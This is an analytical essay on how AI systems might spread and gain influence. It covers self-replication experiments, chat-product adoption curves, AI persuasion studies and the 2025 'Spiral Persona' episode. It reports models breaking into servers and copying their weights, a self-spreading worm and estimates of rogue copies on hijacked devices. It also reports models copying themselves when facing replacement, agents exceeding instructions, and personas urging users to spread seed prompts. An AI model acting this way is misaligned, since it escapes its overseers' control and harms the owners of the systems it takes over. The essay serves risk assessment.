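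The spreading took place in a simulation, on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices behind a firewall. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. No other open-weight model in the test completed the full cycle. The imitation devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the process from a separate server and left a working copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, on each machine it reached.

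Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the instructions explicitly told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections, according to The Dispute Index. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

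It is fair to object to treating the result as evidence of propensity, because the test used explicit instructions, but every capability test needs them. The missing login is a real weakness, and Zhou and Freeman say it makes their result an upper bound. The Palisade and Toronto experiments help here because they did require the models to break in. The most serious objection to the headline result is that the directing model ran on a server elsewhere. A population that depends on such a server has a central point that somebody can switch off, and Zhou and Freeman worry about cheap devices mainly because a population running on them would have no such point.

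Zhou and Freeman write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Saxton (2026) quotes them in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, then describes trying a model with one billion weights on the small computer that controls his house. The model had permission to operate three devices, but it tried to switch on a garage light that was not one of them and does not exist. This is a single anecdote about a model far smaller than the ones Anthropic tested, but it gives some idea of what fits on one cheap device.

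Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a model with fewer than 30 billion weights will match GLM-5.2 in this test by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their historical rate. They expect that small models which spread their own weights may be possible soon afterwards. As of early December 2026, no published test appeared to have settled the forecast.

A model of that size had in a sense already done something harder. Qwen3.6-27B broke into servers and copied its own weights in May, five months before Zhou and Freeman wrote that small models still make mistakes when they have to combine the steps. The two findings are compatible, since Qwen3.6-27B also failed two times in three and ran on data-centre chips. But whether small models appear able to do this depends heavily on the test. If the forecast comes true, a small model will be able to direct the copying in a simulated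 network. It would still have to do the same on real devices, where it would run at a fraction of a token per second and owners would sometimes unplug the hardware.

### What sets the pace

If every copy made another every 54 minutes, one copy would become more than a hundred million within a day. Each would need a chip like the ones in the Palisade chain, and the world has far fewer than that. The chain could grow so fast because there was always another server available that had a suitable chip and was easy to break into. Zhou and Freeman expect a population on cheap devices to take days to double. If doubling took three days, growth would be 80 times slower.

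The natural explanation is that finding usable machines takes far longer than copying onto them, but the comparison alone doesn't establish this, because cheap devices are slow at everything. At 0.39 tokens a second, a job that needs 100,000 tokens takes about three days even if the next device is immediately available.

The Toronto experiment is more informative because the worm did its reasoning on GPUs. The worm's longest lines of copies averaged 5.1 generations in a week, or about 33 hours per generation, which is 37 times slower than the Palisade chain. Once the worm controlled a machine, it copied itself there in 88% of cases, so most of the delay probably came from finding a way into each machine. The number of copies doubled about every 1.6 days on average, and presumably grew faster early on, before the worm started running out of machines to infect.

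A model that gains control of a server can still fail to copy itself. In the Palisade tests, Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server in 64% of the runs where it didn't refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19%. Qwen3.5-35B gained control in 36% of such runs and never produced a copy. Its successor of the same size gained control in 81% and produced a copy in 13%. Better models will fail less often at this step, and as they do, the supply of vulnerable machines will matter more.

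That supply consists of a small number of powerful machines, mostly in data centres where somebody is likely to notice an unauthorised program, and a very large number of weak ones. 量子位 reports a calculation based on Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, many of them cheap television boxes. If each copy of the Gemma model ran on a group of 15 boxes, two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies. Starting from one copy and doubling every three days, the population would reach that size in about seven weeks if nobody removed any copies.

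The copies on all two million television boxes would together have about as much computing power as 40 H100 chips, according to 量子位, and the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second implies rather less. At October's transaction price, 40 H100s rent for about $2,600 a day, so a system would have to take over two million devices to save that much. By the standard of the self-funding equation, that is a very poor return. A system would have more reason to do it to survive, since the copies would run without rented hardware and, if they no longer needed a directing server, nobody could switch them all off from one place. That could make the system hard to get rid of, though the boxes would give it very little capacity to influence anything.

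### Whether models try without being told

The AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication during the years when AI systems' measured capability for it rose from 5% to 60%. This is the most reassuring result so far, and it suggests that being able to self-copy doesn't automatically make a system inclined to do it.

Air and colleagues cite two studies in which models tried to copy themselves when the situation gave them a reason. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues put models under operational pressure with access to a Kubernetes cluster, and more than half tried to replicate.

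Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs across many machines, and it is routinely used to start extra copies of a program when the load rises. A model that does this under pressure may simply be doing what a human administrator would do. This would still count as self-copying and use up somebody's computing budget. But it is weak evidence that models have a goal of spreading, and stronger evidence that self-copying could begin as a side effect of ordinary work.

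These results don't contradict the institute's, because a model that never copies itself in a neutral test may do so when it has a deadline, administrator access and too few machines. Predicting what happens in deployment would require knowing how often agents face such conditions, and nobody has published a good estimate. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 at least show that models can go far beyond their instructions in pursuit of other goals.

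A finding of no attempts is also weaker evidence against rare behaviour than it seems. If a model makes no attempt in 1,000 runs, its true rate could still be as high as three in a thousand, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even one attempt per million sessions would mean a thousand attempts a week in a service with a billion sessions a week. Most would presumably fail, since an ordinary session doesn't include a prepared server. Repeated failures would also give a developer who was monitoring for them plenty of warning.

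Leading developers have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and in 2026 dropped it from the capabilities that trigger that tier of safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases. The timing is odd, because success rates have just begun to climb, though one could argue that copying does little harm by itself and that other thresholds cover the hacking it requires.

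Evidence about whether models are inclined to copy themselves doesn't help much if a person releases a self-copying system on purpose, which Air and colleagues treat as a separate threat. The person gives the instruction, so the remaining obstacle inside the model is its tendency to refuse. In the Palisade tests, refusals ranged from 62% of runs for Qwen3.5-122B to none for Qwen3.6-35B, and anyone who has a model's weights can try to train it not to refuse. A population of copies that a person started might grow just as fast as one that a model started on its own.

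## How AI adoption spreads and when use becomes authority

An AI system that people choose to use doesn't have to break into computers or earn money to rent them, because its developer pays for the machines. How fast it spreads depends on how quickly people adopt it, and marketing researchers have studied the adoption of other products since the 1960s.

### The Bass model

Frank Bass published the standard model of how new products spread in 1969. *Too Human to Model* (2025), a paper on simulating societies with language models, mentions colour television and renewable energy among the things researchers have since applied it to. The model is a single equation:

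dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, and 1 − F is the share who haven't yet. Those who haven't adopt at a yearly rate p because of advertising or other outside promotion. They also adopt at a yearly rate qF because of earlier adopters' recommendations or example, and this rate rises as F grows.

At first nearly all growth comes from p, because there is hardly anyone to imitate. If q is larger than p, growth then speeds up, and it slows again when few people are left to join. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives p + (q − p)F − qF², which is largest when F = (q − p)/2q. To find out when that happens, one solves the equation for time, starting from F = 0:

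(p + q)t = ln[(p + qF) / (p(1 − F))]

At the F of fastest growth, the fraction in the square brackets simplifies to q/p, so the time of fastest growth is

t = ln(q/p)/(p + q)

In 1990, Sultan, Farley and Lehmann averaged the results of 213 published applications of the model and got p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year. With these values, growth is fastest after about 6.2 years, when 46% of the eventual adopters have joined and another 11% are joining each year. Individual products differ a lot from the average. With p = 0.01 and the same q, growth peaks after 9.3 years.

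Few estimates of p and q exist for AI. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) reviews the literature and finds only a handful of quantitative models. One study it describes, of a single US higher education institution, found that AI spread 2.34 times faster than classical benchmarks. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), which argues that voice and AI input will displace the keyboard, puts q at 0.8 for such input. With the average p, adoption would then peak earlier, at about four years. But the paper takes its figure from a 2022 publication, which is unlikely to reflect the adoption of ChatGPT and its rivals.

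### ChatGPT compared with the average product

ChatGPT's user numbers are better evidence. ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after OpenAI launched it in November 2022. It had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to Faisal, and passed a billion at the end of July. On 29 September, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (*Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек*, 2026). The table compares these numbers with the average Bass curve, scaled to match the September figure.

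| Date | Reported users | Average Bass curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of January 2023 | 100 million | 28 million |
| Late February 2026 | over 900 million | 930 million |
| End of July 2026 | over 1 billion | 1.12 billion |
| End of September 2026 | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion (by construction) |
| Early December 2026 | about 1.2 billion | 1.29 billion |

ChatGPT started much faster than the curve, though the first figure exaggerates this a little because it counts monthly users. The 2026 figures fit the curve quite well, but only if ChatGPT will eventually have 5.5 billion weekly users, which is implausible because only about six billion people use the internet and more than a billion of them live in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. The real ceiling is probably lower, so ChatGPT is probably further along its curve than an average product would be after four years. If the ceiling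 is three billion, ChatGPT has reached 40% of it and is close to its fastest growth, while if it is two billion, ChatGPT is at 60% and growth should already be slowing. We can't yet tell from the user numbers which ceiling is right.

Recent growth has also been too uneven to fit a smooth curve. ChatGPT took about five months to go from 900 million to a billion weekly users, then two months to add another 200 million. On 2 November Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, again gave the total as 1.2 billion, which IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reported as a gain of 200 million in two months. OpenAI had announced the same total five weeks earlier, so most of the gain must have come before October. The total was still about 1.2 billion in December. Because it is rounded, ChatGPT could have added nearly 100 million users without the total changing, so growth may have continued, but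 it has evidently slowed since the summer. According to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, OpenAI had aimed to reach a billion by the end of 2025. It missed that target by seven months.

This is still very fast compared with earlier products. ChatGPT took three years and eight months to reach a billion weekly users. CTV News says Facebook took six years to reach a billion, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* says eight and a half. The two sources probably start counting at different points, since Facebook opened to students in 2004 and to the general public in 2006. Facebook's billion also counted monthly users, and a billion monthly users is easier to reach than a billion weekly users.

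The Bass model assumes that people adopt once and never leave, so it doesn't quite fit counts of weekly users, which fall when people lose interest. *Toward a new AI winter?* argues that adoption spreading through networks can go through chaotic booms and busts, which the basic model cannot produce.

An average over a billion people also hides large differences between groups. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that 80% of students at one elite college had taken up generative AI for their studies in under two years. The average Bass curve reaches only about 9% in that time. By February 2024, 23% of US adults had used ChatGPT at least once. Of the students who used AI, 20% had started in autumn 2023, 24% in spring 2024 and 31% in autumn 2024. Students copying one another could explain this acceleration, but the paper points out that improvements in the models could too. A large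 q doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and neither requires the AI to have persuaded anyone.

### Muse and Meta's existing users

The fastest recent case is Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta launched in the US and Canada on 8 September 2026. It can browse the web, send emails and book travel for its user. More than 10 million people set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is about one in 40 people in the two countries.

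Meta also owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so it could promote Muse to a large share of the population without buying an advertisement. It has not said how many Muse users came that way, but the timing of the growth hints that promotion mattered more than users recruiting each other. The app had passed 5 million downloads by 1 October (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta's Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*), and Meta announced the 10 million accounts on 21 October. That is roughly 220,000 new users a day in the first three weeks and 250,000 a day in the next three. If users had mainly been recruiting each other, the daily number should have risen much more steeply. Outside promotion produces a nearly constant number while most people have yet to join.

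If promotion explains all the growth, and everyone in the two countries is a potential adopter, p was about 0.22 a year, seven times the average for other products. The estimate is rough because a download is not the same as an account and friends can recommend an app to each other within days. News coverage counts as outside promotion too, and a free agent from a company without Meta's audience might have had a good start as well.

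*Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors Muse had started at more than twice the level of Threads, Meta's text-based social network. He must have been measuring something other than sign-ups, because Threads signed up about 100 million people in its first five days in 2023. People could join Threads with their existing Instagram accounts, and many soon stopped using it. Letting people join with existing accounts can evidently attract a very large number who don't stay.

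Sign-ups are very weak evidence of how persuasive the AI is, because someone who taps on a Muse promotion in Instagram has not yet talked to Muse. Any skill the agent has at persuasion can only affect whether people keep using it, what they let it do and whether they recommend it. Zuckerberg said that a quarter of the people who adopted Muse use it daily, which would be about 2.5 million. Daily use is also weak evidence of persuasion, because people keep using tools that are simply useful.

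### From asking to letting the system decide

In a user count, someone who asks for a recipe counts the same as someone who hands over their email account. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025), a mathematical framework for the adoption of AI agents, describes a user who first tries a chatbot, then gets help inside the tools they already use, and finally delegates work to an agent that plans and acts. In the framework, adoption rises as systems become more reliable, fit better into existing work and can carry out tasks themselves. To understand authority, it is useful to divide the path into slightly different stages: asking the system, following its advice, giving it access to accounts and letting it decide.

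**Asking** accounts for nearly all measured adoption, including ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. It gives the system no power to act, and users can stop at any time with nothing to undo.

**Following advice** is much harder to measure, because people usually act on advice where the company can't see. Companies count messages, but that doesn't show whether the person then took the job or sold the house. Shopping is a partial exception. Zuckerberg said it was the most common use of Muse, with an average purchase of over $200. In the first week, Meta had to ask Stripe, which processes the payments, to raise its credit limits. These buyers clearly trusted Muse to handle a purchase, but the sales figures don't show whether they bought anything different from what they would have chosen alone.

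**Giving access** means connecting the system to accounts such as email, a calendar or a means of payment. Muse and OpenAI's Dots both depend on this. When Dots came out in September, an individual needed a subscription of at least $100 a month. OpenAI opened them to the $20 plan on 2 December, and its business plans also include them. OpenAI has over 100 million paying subscribers, so at most about that many people can use Dots, but it did not announce how many do.

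Access also affects people who never adopted the system, such as anyone who reads an email an agent sends. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so that people can copy them into a conversation. If one person in a group of ten does this, the other nine are also working with the agent but aren't counted as subscribers.

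**Letting the system decide** is the step with the least data, and no company has published how many users have taken it. In the US, subscribers approve their Dots' purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, but approval covers only the last part of a decision. One of OpenAI's examples is a Dot that watches several websites for apartments matching the user's budget and preferences. If it looks at 200 apartments and sends the user five, the user chooses among those five, and the Dot has already rejected the other 195. A small quirk in how it judges apartments would affect the outcome, and the user couldn't easily notice it.

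Standing assignments of this kind also let an AI's influence continue when the user does nothing. A chatbot's influence ends when the user loses interest and stops asking it questions, but a Dot assigned to watch someone's internet bill keeps watching it even if they forget about the Dot. OpenAI describes these tasks as "ongoing responsibilities", and they presumably go on until the user or the company ends them.

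Some people already seem to use Muse, Meta's agent, without asking it for anything. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported, using internal data from a few weeks after the launch, that more than 3 million people prompted Muse at least once a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. So perhaps a million people a week used it without prompting it. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas", and many of the million may have been responding to such suggestions, on topics chosen by Muse.

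Authority over purchases can serve the company as well as the user. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale, and Osmonbekov notes that Muse could give Meta more say over which sellers people discover and where they spend. If Meta adjusts Muse to favour certain shops, the influence is mainly Meta's. Muse could also favour well-known brands without anyone at Meta intending it, which would be the system's own influence, but the two could look the same to outsiders.

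Users grant authority to a product, but the model behind it can change. In November, OpenAI began sending different Dots tasks to different models, some of them cheaper than its best one, according to Forlini. OpenAI also released two newer models that month. The permissions users had granted stayed in place. A new model can therefore start with account access that users granted while an earlier model was running, even though the new model may have different dispositions. Delegated authority is thus a very efficient way for a new model to gain influence, but an old model can't rely on it to keep influence, because the company can move all of its users to a successor at once.

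### Why institutions take longer

Individuals can try an AI assistant the day they hear of it, but institutions take longer to adopt one. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* reports that individual doctors took up AI scribes (software that drafts consultation notes) within months, while institutions needed 18 to 24 months to reorganise their documentation around them. The paper offers little evidence for the exact figures, but the distinction between individual and institutional adoption is useful. A doctor adopts a scribe by installing it, while a hospital has adopted it in a stronger sense once its billing, record-keeping and staffing depend on it.

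Official statistics mostly measure the weaker sense, and they are published later than company announcements. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up by almost half from 13.5% in 2024, so firms are starting to use AI fairly quickly. But the figure covers every kind of AI, including older kinds like image recognition, and it includes firms that use AI very little. In government, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2024, compared with 32 in 2023. Each use might be a trial in one office or a system that thousands of people rely on. OpenAI's claim to reach more than two million businesses also doesn't show how much each business uses its products.

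Purchasing and liability are two reasons organisations are slow to adopt AI. A large organisation usually needs a budget, a security review and a contract, and a public body often has to invite competing bids as well. Organisations may also be liable for a chatbot's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discounted fare, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Organisations have good reason to test first, because passing on a chatbot's bad advice could mean compensating thousands of people, whereas a person who takes such advice mostly harms themselves.

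Integration probably takes longest. An assistant that handles insurance claims needs access to the claims database, rules about which claims it may settle, staff who know when to overrule it, and a record of what it did. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, expects some businesses to be less willing than others to open themselves to agents like Muse, because they don't want to give up their direct relationship with customers.

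Software companies can bypass some of this. An organisation that already pays for ChatGPT's enterprise plan has finished its buying process, and because Dots are on by default there, employees may have an agent before anybody has decided that they should. They get access this way much sooner than the 18 to 24 months suggest, but the reorganisation that follows isn't any shorter.

The factors that delay an institution's decision to adopt AI also make that decision hard to undo. A person can cancel an assistant they dislike in a few minutes, and an organisation can block a chatbot just as quickly. But an organisation that has rebuilt a process around an AI system needs a replacement, which may require another round of bids, another security review and another year of integration. The employees who used to do the work may have left or forgotten how. Contracts can delay the change by a year or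 more.

Other organisations may also have adapted by then. Meta and partners including Shopify and Walmart are developing the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how a customer's agent deals with a business's agent. Li expects agents to stop navigating websites the way people do. If shops then put less effort into their websites, customers who give up their agents will find it harder to shop. This is speculative, since the protocol is still under development, but something similar happened when banks closed branches after most of their customers had moved online.

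The long delay also affects which model gains the influence. If an organisation takes two years to rebuild a process, its supplier will replace the underlying model several times in that period. The organisation ends up depending on the supplier's service. A particular model's dispositions carry over only if the supplier keeps them in the successors, so the organisation's slow and durable decision to adopt AI mostly strengthens the supplier.

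### Where adoption levels off

In the Bass equation, growth stops when everyone who would ever adopt has done so. For a service that aims at the whole world, the limit is the number of people who are online, speak a language the service handles well and live where it is available. ChatGPT has reached perhaps a quarter of them. At its present size it could double at most twice more. (The computing power needed to serve everyone may set a lower limit.)

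Competition lowers the limit for each system, though it can make the whole market grow faster. Suppose two rival assistants each have the average p and q, and each person picks only one. Both advertise, which doubles the effect of outside promotion, but word of mouth doesn't double because each assistant's users recommend only their own. The combined market then follows the Bass equation with 2p in place of p. It grows fastest after 4.2 years instead of 6.2, and each assistant ends up with half of the users.

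Real users don't have to pick only one AI system, and many put questions to several chatbots, which takes little extra effort. They have more reason to delegate a task to a single agent, because two agents answering the same emails or booking the same flight would cause trouble. Muse, Dots and a similar agent from the startup Instinct therefore compete more directly than chatbots do, and whichever one somebody connects first has an advantage. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, expects AI to follow the pattern of earlier computing markets, in which a few companies capture most of the value and open-source communities provide a lasting counterweight. If he is right, the leading systems could each still reach a very large number of people.

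Attention also limits use, because reading a chatbot's answers takes time and even an enthusiast will ask only so many questions in a day. An agent that works in the background needs much less of the user's time, mostly for approvals. A user who receives 30 approval requests a day has an obvious reason to tell the agent to stop asking about the small ones.

Authority can therefore keep growing after the number of users levels off. ChatGPT's reported weekly users stayed at about 1.2 billion between the end of September and early December 2026, and in that period OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its $20 plan.

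## Persuasion, trust and people who recruit others

The q in the Bass equation represents word of mouth, but it doesn't explain why one user brings in another. Some people recommend a tool because it saved them an afternoon. An AI system could also gain recruiters by changing what people believe about politics or about the system itself, which depends on how persuasive it is. Researchers have measured persuasiveness carefully, but they know much less about whether persuaded people recruit others. Most of the evidence on that comes from one strange episode in 2025.

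### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or one of six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

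The human persuaders ranged from novices to experts. The random laypeople came from an online survey panel, and the selected laypeople had done best in a three-week persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had already held a median of about 10,000 conversations. Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

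| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. The best individual human, a coached debater, moved opinion by an estimated 9.9 points.

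The coaching took eight hours. Debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about half as many checkable claims again per conversation, but the gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be chance. (A comparison within the first experiment alone puts the AI's lead over the uncoached debaters at 6.0 points, so the coaching may have helped more than the table suggests.)

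The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This finding doesn't help human persuaders much, because they can't write as fast as the AI.

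The setting also favoured the AI. Debaters train to speak and canvassers presumably work mostly in person, but here they had to type to strangers and couldn't paste in prepared text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was just over three times as large, but that ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is also a small sacrifice.

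In all four experiments the researchers decided what the AI should argue for, so the influence was theirs more than the AI's. But the results show how much a system could achieve if it had its own tendency to push people in some direction. That tendency wouldn't have to be deliberate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier work in which chatbots shifted people's political views without being instructed to persuade.

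### More claims, fewer of them true

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes a model persuasive by testing 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. A model with ten times the training compute was about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, which the researchers attributed to OpenAI's later training. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point, which is surprising given how much people worry about AI tailoring arguments to individuals.

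Of the eight styles of argument in the study, supplying facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Extra training in persuasion raised the effect of an eight-billion-parameter open-weight model, small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims across all the conversations as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points. In those conditions the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate, roughly twice the average share.

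Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested whether false claims persuade better, perhaps because they can be more striking, by telling one model to make up information. The model made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims than a cause of persuasion.

That is not very reassuring, because people don't seem to notice the errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with false claims as with true ones. A system that is careless about facts would therefore lose little persuasiveness, at least until somebody checks its claims.

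### How long persuasion lasts and how many people it reaches

A month after talking to GPT-4o in the 2025 study, people retained between 36% and 42% of the initial change in opinion. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. When the researchers offered participants in the donation experiment a new bonus after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

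The decay evidently slows down. If 60% of the remaining change in opinion faded every month, 1% would be left after five months, but about 14% was. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues. A lasting shift of two points could decide a close referendum, but it probably wouldn't turn someone into a campaigner.

People who use an assistant every day could hear the same argument many times. Suppose a monthly conversation moves a person by 13 points each time, and 40% of the change lasts until the next one. If the effects add up, the person would eventually be about 9 points above their starting position even just before the next conversation. Nobody has tested whether they add up, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

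They also point out that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness, because audience size varies much more. In their experiments, the AI models were less than three times as persuasive as random members of the public, while audiences range from one person to more than a billion. An argument that moves a million people by half a point shifts opinion more in total than one that moves ten thousand people by 13 points.

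The participants were also paid to spend 14 minutes on a political conversation, which few people would do unpaid with a stranger's chatbot. A popular assistant can get people to talk to it more easily, since its users return by choice and start the conversations themselves. In this respect, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are a bigger advantage than any improvement in its arguments.

### Whether distrust keeps people away

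In most countries a majority thinks AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, according to surveys from more than 30 countries, carried out between 2024 and 2026 and compiled in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). People in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic and the most willing to trust their governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans expect less from it and are more sceptical. According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), more than 80% of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Unease might be expected to limit AI's influence, and the share of people worldwide who say AI products make them nervous has risen to 52%.

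These questions measure trust in an AI system only indirectly. People can trust their government to regulate AI and still doubt a chatbot's advice about a rash, and people who expect profound change may fear it.

Distrust doesn't seem to keep people from using AI. Muse spread quickly in the US and Canada, where people are sceptical of AI, and ChatGPT gained most of its users while nervousness was rising. We can't tell from national averages whether the nervous people and the users are the same people, but it would be odd if nearly all the users came from the half of the population that isn't nervous.

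Distrust may limit how much authority people give AI more than how much they use it. Somebody who doubts a chatbot can still ask it a question and check the answer, but they need some trust in an agent before they connect it to their bank account. The surveys don't distinguish between these two decisions.

Advertising may provide a better test. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), 46% of people across 32 countries said they would trust a generative AI tool less if advertisers influenced its answers, and in 15 countries a majority said so. They may still use it, though. Meta's plan to charge businesses when Muse helps them make a sale will show whether people who trust an assistant less also let it do less.

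People who are wary of AI may not be much harder for it to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't reduce its effect.

### The reproduction number

None of the persuasion experiments measured whether participants went on to persuade anyone else. A useful measure of this is the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each recruit goes on to recruit. Epidemiologists use the same measure for infections.

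If R is 0.5, a hundred recruits bring in 50 people, who bring in 25, who bring in 12 or 13, and so on. Added up, the original hundred bring in about a hundred more before recruitment stops. In general, N recruits bring in a total of

N × R/(1 − R)

further people, provided R is below 1. At 0.9, a hundred recruits bring in 900 more. Above 1, each round is larger than the last. At 1.2, the tenth round alone adds about 620 people, and growth continues until there are too few people left to recruit.

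R is the number of new people each recruit reaches multiplied by the share of them who join. If a recruit's posts reach 1,000 new people and one in 2,000 of them joins, R is 0.5. Tripling either the audience or the share who join would raise R to 1.5, but most recruiters would find it easier to triple their audience.

How fast a group grows depends on both R and how long each round of recruiting takes. With an R of 2, each round brings in twice as many recruits as the last, but a round could take a week or a year.

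The number of recruits can also grow even when R is below 1, because people can join without a recruiter. Suppose a change to a chatbot causes 1,000 people a month to take up a new belief without being recruited by anyone, and R is 0.5. Including the people they go on to recruit, the total approaches 2,000 new believers a month. If the chatbot gains users, the monthly figure rises further, although R hasn't changed and the belief would die out if the chatbot stopped producing it.

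### The spiral personas of 2025

The best-documented case of people recruiting on behalf of an AI is in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong. Adele Lopez had set out to investigate reports of psychosis in chatbot users. She searched hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and recorded 115 cases. She worked by hand so that an AI couldn't interfere with the results.

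Most of the cases didn't involve psychosis. In a typical case, a user reported in April 2025 that their ChatGPT had "awakened" as a persona, a character with a name and personality. By May the user was introducing the persona on Reddit and posting long statements in which it described its own consciousness. The user largely stopped posting about their earlier interests. Many of the statements focused on spirals and recursion, so Lopez called the characters Spiral Personas.

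By June the user and the persona usually had a joint project. Many users posted prompts, known as seeds, meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half worked. Users also saved descriptions of their persona, often at its suggestion, so they could restart it later or move it to another company's model. They founded forums, and some wrote manifestos partly to get the ideas into the training data of future models.

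Another common project was campaigning for AI rights, with much the same demands in each case. Lopez was more comfortable with this than with anything else she found, because it was mostly open and honest, and many of the users seemed to care about the issue themselves.

She traced almost all the cases to ChatGPT and probably to GPT-4o. Other models could keep a persona going but rarely started one unprompted. This is one of the clearer examples of an AI system's own influence, because OpenAI presumably had not intended it. It also needed no copies beyond those already serving customers.

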